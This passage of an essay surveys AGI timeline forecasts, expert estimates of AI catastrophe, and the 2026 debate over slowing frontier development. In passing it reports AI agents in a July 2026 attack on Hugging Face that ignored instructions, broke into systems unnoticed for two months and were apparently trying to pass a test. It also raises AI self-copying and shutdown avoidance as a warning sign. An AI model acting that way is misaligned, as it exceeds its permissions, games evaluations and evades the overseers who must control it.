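| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | The same | | about 2030 |
| Kokotajlo; Lifland | January 2026 | Automated Coder | | late 2029; early 2032 |
| Kokotajlo; Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | | mid-2028; mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo; Halstead; Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | November 2027; January 2029; January 2030 |
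| All authors of the update | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| FRI's experts; superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050; 2047 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
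| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | | October 2032 |

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025, then earlier in each 2026 update. In November it gave a 35 to 65% chance that AGI, as it defines the term, would arrive before 2028.

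Some of these changes came from data and some from judgment. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated that time horizons double every four months, so this change alone moved his forecast for the Automated Coder about six months earlier.

In August the project added a method based on "uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift was 1.2, the upper end of what METR measured in its follow-up trial, the date would be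 about May 2029. If it was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date would be autumn 2027.

The uncertainty around each median is also very large. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The November update came less than three months later, and its largest cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anyone who thinks that assessment is weak evidence has reason to stay closer to the August dates.

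### How much comes from definitions

The AI Impacts survey shows how much a question's wording can matter. It gave a date of 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for machines that can take over every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should not be later than the first.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains a similar gap in the previous survey by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents in its definitions to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. A more likely cause is that the occupation question led people to think of particular jobs, including the hardest to automate. Portfolio.hu reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

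Metaculus's forecast dates for its two milestones are about four years apart. The weaker milestone requires a system to pass tests of language, mathematics and video games. The stronger one adds a long conversation with judges who try to identify the machine, and the assembly of a complicated model car. Some of the gap is therefore the extra time forecasters expect robotics to take.

The AI Futures Project, AI Impacts and FRI's experts disagree about the pace of progress, and their different definitions don't explain the gaps between their dates. The AI Futures Project expects AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks two decades before FRI's experts expect it to beat a 90th-percentile professional, even though the first milestone is harder. AI Impacts' milestone is also harder than FRI's, because it includes physical work, but its date is eight years earlier.

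The forecasts differ partly because they rest on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. FRI's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. That implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the panel's median without this assumption would be later than 2050.

FRI's experts were also predicting what their own panel would say, since the question was whether most panellists would agree that AGI exists. According to *Introducing LEAP*, an online discussion of the panel, FRI first presented the result of an earlier question of this kind as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match. Someone could make that prediction while being certain that most of the panel would choose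 another scenario. FRI corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the difference.

The method used to combine answers also affects a survey's result. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. Suppose that 45% of respondents are certain of AGI by 2035 and the others are certain it will come in 2100. The average probability stays at 45% until 2100, so the 50% date is 2100. If a tenth of all respondents switched to the first group, the date would jump to 2035. A modest change in opinion can therefore cause a large change in a survey's headline date.

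AI Impacts' dates have nevertheless moved earlier with each survey. The year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The largest change followed the release of ChatGPT. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for the 2023 figure. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, so a change in who answered probably does not explain the shift.

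Individual experts are also very unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the founding paper of FRI's panel, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Whether researchers think scaling is enough

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025 in its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

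The phrase "current AI approaches" could mean only larger pretraining, or it could also include reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools. OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model only six months before the report appeared. The phrase also excludes methods not yet invented, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect one new idea to lead to AGI within five years. The respondents were not a random sample of AI researchers, and academics may know less than company staff about unreleased models.

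A newer but smaller survey had a more even result. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods are enough and 26% said they might be. This survey offered a middle answer and reached different people, so it does not show that opinion has changed since the AAAI survey. Its answers are also hard to reconcile, because more respondents said AGI already exists (22%) than said current methods are enough to reach it.

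The AAAI question concerns only the method, so it does not measure risk. In Severin Field's survey, described below, 27% of AI experts agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least half of the experts therefore agreed with the second statement but not the first.

### Estimates of catastrophe

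Estimates of risk are even harder to compare than timelines because the outcomes they cover range from large financial losses to the end of humanity. The table includes figures from FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament and its follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues). It also includes an estimate by experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reported in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

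| Who | Outcome caused by AI | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, FRI tournament, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, FRI tournament, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| "Concerned" group, *Roots of Disagreement*, May 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 20% |
| "Skeptic" group, *Roots of Disagreement*, May 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% |
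| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No date | 10% |
| Over 270 experts, MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion | Five years, without further safeguards | 10% |

An estimate means little without its definition. The last two rows both give 10%, but a cyberattack that cost $150 billion would count as a catastrophe in the last row and fall far short of the outcome in the row above.

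AI Impacts' respondents put the risk at 18.3% on average, well above their median of 10%, because a minority gave very high figures. About a quarter put it at 25% or more. The median was 5% in 2023. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents staff at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

According to Portfolio.hu, 83% of the same researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. A third wanted AI development to slow down, and another third wanted it to speed up.

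Some company insiders give much higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%. Both gave these estimates in interviews with Palisade Research, a non-profit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and admits that the interviewees are not a representative sample.

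### Two groups that could not persuade each other

*Roots of Disagreement* investigated why informed people give such different estimates. Between April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI very unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were seriously concerned about one. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers with knowledge of AI. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

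Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held moderated video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

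Each group could describe the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. Both groups also expected powerful AI to arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The possibility that some people would survive in remote places explains only part of the gap between their extinction estimates. The concerned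 group still put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity at 32%, while the sceptics put it at 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk. The participants and researchers suggested about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

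Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore cannot expect more than a 10% chance of moving above 1%, since a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to that average. A sceptic could still change their estimate a lot after a real surprise, but should think such a change unlikely beforehand.

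The sceptics would learn most from real demonstrations of AI seeking power or from new lethal technology, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 resembles the demonstrations the sceptics had in mind, although METR found that the AI agents involved were mainly trying to pass a test.

These differences reflected two general views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI. Much of the dispute over catastrophe by 2100 is therefore about timing.

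The study was small, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose the participants for their opposing views, so it cannot show how common each view is. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, also helped choose the concerned group.

### Knowledge of the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) offers a different explanation, which is that many sceptics do not know the arguments. He surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the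 rest.

Field found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to want AGI soon. The other expects AI to develop drives of its own and knows more about safety research.

This evidence cannot show that ignorance causes scepticism, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field also took part in. They were only about ten people, but they knew the terms and worried about the risk, so they could have produced much of the correlation. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed answered, and those already interested in safety may have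 been more likely to answer.

Field also gave his respondents a short text to read, and it barely changed their opinions. In *Roots of Disagreement*, sceptics spent weeks on the arguments without changing their minds. Together, these results suggest that teaching experts the terminology would not end the dispute. But the sceptics in that study already held firm views when they joined, and a researcher who has never considered the question might be easier to persuade.

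### How past forecasts have fared

Many forecasts about the pace of AI progress can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months. If the same factor applied to a leader's prediction of AGI in two years, AGI would arrive in two to six years.

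The table combines Todd's examples with one from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the first row.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
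| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

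Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. The experts on FRI's panel came closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or give substantial help by 2040. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up, that will be an even worse mistake than Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

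Todd attributes his own errors partly to thinking that the faster progress since 2024 might be temporary. He also misread early scores. If a model's score doubles at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so progress can be rapid even when scores are low.

The seven misses in the table are closer to one large surprise than to seven independent ones, because models that improve faster than expected beat forecasts on many tests at once. Todd also writes for an audience that follows AGI closely, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reached a similar conclusion. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

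Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the two companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's effects lag well behind its abilities, but it does not show how long the lag will last.

The AI Futures Project has also checked its scenario, *AI 2027*, against events. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the project had raised this estimate to 70–90%. In the scenario, AI takes over coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months and happen in March 2028. At 70–90%, it would happen between June 2027 and January 2028. In November the project concluded from METR's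 findings that the speedup AI was giving research was five months ahead of the scenario.

The project assessed its own forecasts, and their accuracy depends on the measure. Revenue has exceeded the scenario's forecast, while Naam estimates that what AI agents can reliably do in real research is less than a hundredth of what the scenario projected. *AI 2027* has been one of the more accurate published forecasts of test scores and sales, but it is too early to test its central prediction that automated research leads to superintelligence within about a year.

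### From benchmarks to catastrophe

People who forecast benchmarks well deserve some trust on how soon capable systems will arrive. Those who repeatedly underestimated progress, including most superforecasters, should probably move their dates earlier. Earlier dates affect estimates of the risk of catastrophe much less than one might expect.

In *Roots of Disagreement*, the sceptics and the concerned group give similar chances that powerful AI will arrive by 2100 (90% and 88%) but very different chances of a catastrophe by then (0.12% and 20%). If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing the second chance by the first gives a rough estimate of how likely powerful AI is to cause one, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Even if powerful AI were certain to arrive by 2100, both groups' forecasts would change little. Faster progress could still make powerful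 AI more likely to cause a catastrophe, by leaving less time to make systems safe, but benchmark scores don't measure by how much.

Forecasts of catastrophe are also nearly impossible to score before a catastrophe happens, and afterwards there might be nobody left to score them. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next year and another gives 0.1%. If the year passes safely, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.11. If both repeated their forecasts every year, it would take about 22 safe years to favour the second person tenfold.

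A good record on ordinary questions also doesn't show that someone can forecast decades ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence about skilled forecasters comes from political questions that resolve within two years. In one large comparison, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

Forecasts about warning signs would be a better test, because they concern the disputed steps and will resolve soon enough to be scored. One example is the question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, which has a 2030 deadline.

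## Whether uncertainty calls for urgent action

When to start preparing depends on the forecast date, but also on how likely an early arrival is, how long safeguards take to build, the downsides of acting too soon, and whether people could reverse a mistake. Two people can therefore disagree about step 6 of the argument, that action is urgent, even if they have the same median date, or agree about it with dates 20 years apart.

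### A forecaster with a median of 2050

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by the end of 2050. If she spreads the 40-point increase evenly over those 20 years, each year adds 2 points. Suppose also that safeguards, such as reliable tests, trained inspectors and international agreements, take five years to put in place. If work starts at the beginning of 2027, the safeguards are ready at the end of 2031, and AGI has a 12% chance of arriving before them. If work starts five years later, that chance is 22%.

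Waiting therefore adds 10 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared, even though her median date is more than two decades away. An early start would not fully protect against arrival by 2030, because the safeguards would be unfinished by then. Even unfinished, they might help a little, which would strengthen the case for starting now.

Whether the early start is worth its cost depends on more than the date. It is worthwhile if

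d × c × h × L > K,

where d is the added chance of being unprepared (10% here), c is the chance that AGI without safeguards causes a catastrophe, h is the chance that the safeguards would prevent it, L is the loss, and K is the extra cost of starting now. The table values the loss at ten years of world output, about $1,150 trillion. Most people would put a higher value on human survival, but this figure keeps the result from depending on enormous values for future generations. The values of 0.13% and 23% for c are the rough figures for sceptics and concerned participants in *Roots of Disagreement*.

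| Chance of catastrophe without safeguards (c) | Chance that safeguards prevent it (h) | Most that an early start is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 20% | $5.3 trillion |
| 10% | 20% | $2.3 trillion |
| 10% | 2% | $230 billion |
| 0.13% | 20% | $30 billion |
| 0.13% | 2% | $3 billion |

A $1 billion testing programme would be worth starting now in every row. A slowdown that cost 1% of one year's world output, about $1.15 trillion, would be worthwhile only in the top two rows, even if it offered the same protection.

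Early action can also backfire, for example by letting a more careless developer take the lead, so h has to be a net figure. If an action is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, h is zero and the action is not worth taking even if it is free.

Reversibility can favour either acting early or waiting. The forecaster can cancel a testing programme if the evidence proves reassuring, which favours starting one early, since extinction is permanent. But other precautions are hard to undo, because governments seldom give up new powers. She could also wait without losing anything if a clear warning were certain to come five years ahead.

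### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society may need more time, that no company or country can easily slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist.

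This is a modest form of the argument from long preparation, and people can accept it without believing in a short timeline. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what most employees think, but the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

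In September, Dario Amodei (2026) went further. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents, with the same disregard for instructions, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

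If he is right, the gap between a warning and a disaster could be less than a year, while safeguards may take several years. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described political institutions as slow. But he did not explain how he arrived at 6 to 12 months. The July attack was also a warning that came before any catastrophe, and OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training. However, agents had been breaking into systems for two months before anyone noticed, so the next warning could come later.

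Amodei thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter proposed it. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the example, he thinks h was close to zero in 2023 and has risen since. So acting as early as possible is not always best, even for someone sure of the danger.

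He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, adds an outline for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

Others who fear a catastrophe think this is too little. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz. Nate Soares complained that the July letter played down the danger. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. The comparison leaves out the drawbacks of closing the bridge and the risk that a rival would open another one.

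### Probabilities as a basis for policy

In their newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. Insurers use records of similar events, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because physics connects it to the many small impacts they have observed, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts' high estimates were at least 100 times superforecasters' low estimates.

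A good record does not solve the problem, because scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that they report 1% for anything less likely than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better, even with the more sensitive of two common scoring rules. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still assign a probability of 1% to a one-in-a-million risk.

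Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that it should not base the restriction on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not object to private forecasting, or to forecasts of AI milestones, which can be scored within a few years.

This is a strong objection to basing burdensome restrictions on a particular estimate of catastrophe. But if nobody can estimate c, nobody can show that it is small. One reader of the essay pointed out that uncertainty also undermines its claim that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk, which is also a forecast without a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to a similar point by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable rule for bans, but it hardly applies to spending on tests and defences, which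 limit freedom very little.

They advise governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The $1 billion programme in the example comes close to meeting that standard, because it pays for itself across a nearly 200-fold range of values for c. The reader wanted to add that policies should also work if the risk is high.

### Resilience in place of restriction

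Kapoor and Narayanan instead prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they compare attempts to keep dangerous AI out of circulation with the control of nuclear weapons. Nuclear control has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was workable only because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. Its main techniques are public, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could therefore defeat attempts to restrict it.

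Kapoor and Narayanan cite cybersecurity as evidence for resilience. Programs that search software for flaws have far outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Governments did not ban these tools, and defenders came to rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough, with teenagers able to bring down major websites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and want governments to pay for testing and repairs there. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker still needs these however good a model's advice is.

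Critics fear that restrictions would keep expanding, since each new model would raise the same demand for control. In the 1990s, the US government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities too similar to those of the Anthropic models.

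The case for resilience is strongest for misuse and weaker for loss of control, which could begin inside a laboratory with an unreleased model. DNA screening, for example, would not stop agents from taking over a company's computers. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project also rejects the assumption that society will have decades to adapt. It expects a profound jump in abilities within two to ten years and disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly.

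Resilience also takes a long time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan say it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government is bad at all of this. If restriction can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, they say, investment in resilience is "the urgent priority".

### The price of delay

Slowing AI development could delay cures for deadly diseases. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to six million more deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points would save as many lives on average, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today.

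Whether a year's delay is worthwhile then depends on people's estimates of the risk. The sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement* put the whole risk by 2100 at 0.12%, so the delay would have to remove more than 60% of it to save as many lives as it lost. The concerned group put it at 20%, so removing less than half a percent of that risk would be enough. A year's pause in developing new models may lose fewer than six million lives. If organisations take decades to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the pause would probably delay cures by less than a year.

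Early rules can also target the wrong technology. If a 2023 law had covered only models trained with record amounts of compute, it would have missed GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's proposal to regulate companies' pace based on their pretraining loss has a similar weakness, since step-by-step reasoning made models much more capable without lowering that loss. If LeCun is right that future AI will be built on world models, limits designed for LLMs could burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones.

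### Opposition in government and industry

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's essay appeared. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and protect American dominance. Each government thus had reason to suspect that slowing down would benefit the other.

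LeCun also argued against a slowdown in his Seoul speech in October. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that the way to develop it safely was in the open.

The race with China is the most serious practical objection to a slowdown. Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with tighter chip export controls and better protection against model theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. He thinks the American lead is large enough for this. Kapoor and Narayanan think other countries can match the best models within months. If they are right, even a one-year American slowdown could erase the lead. A joint slowdown would avoid that problem only if each country could check that the other was complying, and the July letter says the tools for doing so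 do not exist.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics also say that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about existential risks makes people less concerned about immediate harms. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, some read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated the risks. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe,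 but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Concern about immediate harms remained higher than concern about existential risks throughout.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The earlier drop was therefore probably a fluke.

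The experiments are good evidence against distraction among ordinary readers. They do not show whether the debate affects research funding or legislators' time, which are limited in a way that concern is not. To support the claim that it does, critics need evidence from budgets and parliamentary agendas.

People who want urgent action may themselves have reason to talk less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about everyday subjects, such as jobs, relationships and mental health, caused more concern.

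### Motives and social circles

Amodei called for a slowdown while his company, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful, and a coordinated slowdown could keep rivals from catching up. But commercial interest does not easily explain why employees of competing companies signed the same letter, or why people who don't sell AI give the same warning.

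Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a social cause. They describe the AI safety community as insular and say that a high estimate of doom has become a sign of belonging to it. Forecasting experts overlap with that community. Mother Jones reports that Christiano and Cotra, who gave two of the starkest warnings of November, are married to each other. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One co-author of its report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR's new rules would require a person in that position to withdraw.

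Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Huang's company sells the chips that faster development requires, and Trump wants America to win the race. Critics of AI alarm also build reputations and audiences on their position, so social pressure to keep a position probably affects both sides.

These facts affect how far outsiders should trust claims they cannot check, though they do not show who is right. Shared circles are a small problem when evidence is public, but a larger one when METR's readers have to accept its judgment about data that Anthropic removed. Two warnings from the same circle should also count for less than two reached independently.

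### Measures that suit different timelines

Kapoor and Narayanan say that both camps already support transparency, auditing and legal protection for outside safety researchers, but that the federal government has done little about them. Incident reporting should be on the same list, since it helps with both ordinary and extreme failures. The table sorts the main proposals by what they would achieve if AGI were still decades away.

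| Measure | Value if AGI is decades away | Cost if the fears prove wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits and incident reports | Expose faults in products already in use | Low |
| DNA screening; better defences for hospitals and power grids | Protect against attackers with or without AI | Moderate public spending |
| Tools to verify a future slowdown | Keep the option open | Moderate, though governments could misuse them |
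| Speed limits on AI that improves AI | Little | Slower research |
| A general pause | Very little | Delayed benefits, and perhaps a lost lead |

The last two proposals make sense only to someone who thinks dangerous systems could arrive within a few years. Even Trump's administration has accepted something like the first. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also says the United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

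Agreement on outside evaluation does not ensure that it works. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, and Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that the companies have withheld some of what an employee would see, in order to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports will mean much until someone decides who audits them and what happens to a company that fails.

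Better evaluation could also help people with different timelines agree in advance on when to do more. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July lecture, Narayanan said that his view of AI as a normal technology holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement. He and Amodei could therefore both support a rule that restrictions begin only if independent evaluators find that AI research has accelerated past a stated point, even though they would expect different findings.

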